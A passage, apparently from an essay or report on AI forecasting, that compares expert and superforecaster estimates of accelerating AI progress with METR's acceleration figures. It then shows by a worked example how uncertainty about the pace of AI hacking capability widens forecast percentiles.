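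The report also cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that in the next few years AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, which is three times as fast. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress on their capability scale roughly doubled in speed in 2024. If that is right, METR's 1.4-fold acceleration for all developers implies about 2.7 times the earlier pace, and its 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic implies about 3.7 times. The superforecasters' 8% now looks low, although the two indices differ and the faster pace has lasted only about a year.

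Uncertainty on this scale can greatly change a plan while barely moving the central estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress in hacking doubles over the next two years, a 20% chance that it halves, and a 60% chance that it stays the same, with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings in each case. The median forecast rises only from 34-fold growth to about 35-fold, but the 80th percentile rises from 82-fold to about 260-fold, and the 20th falls from 14-fold to about 9-fold.
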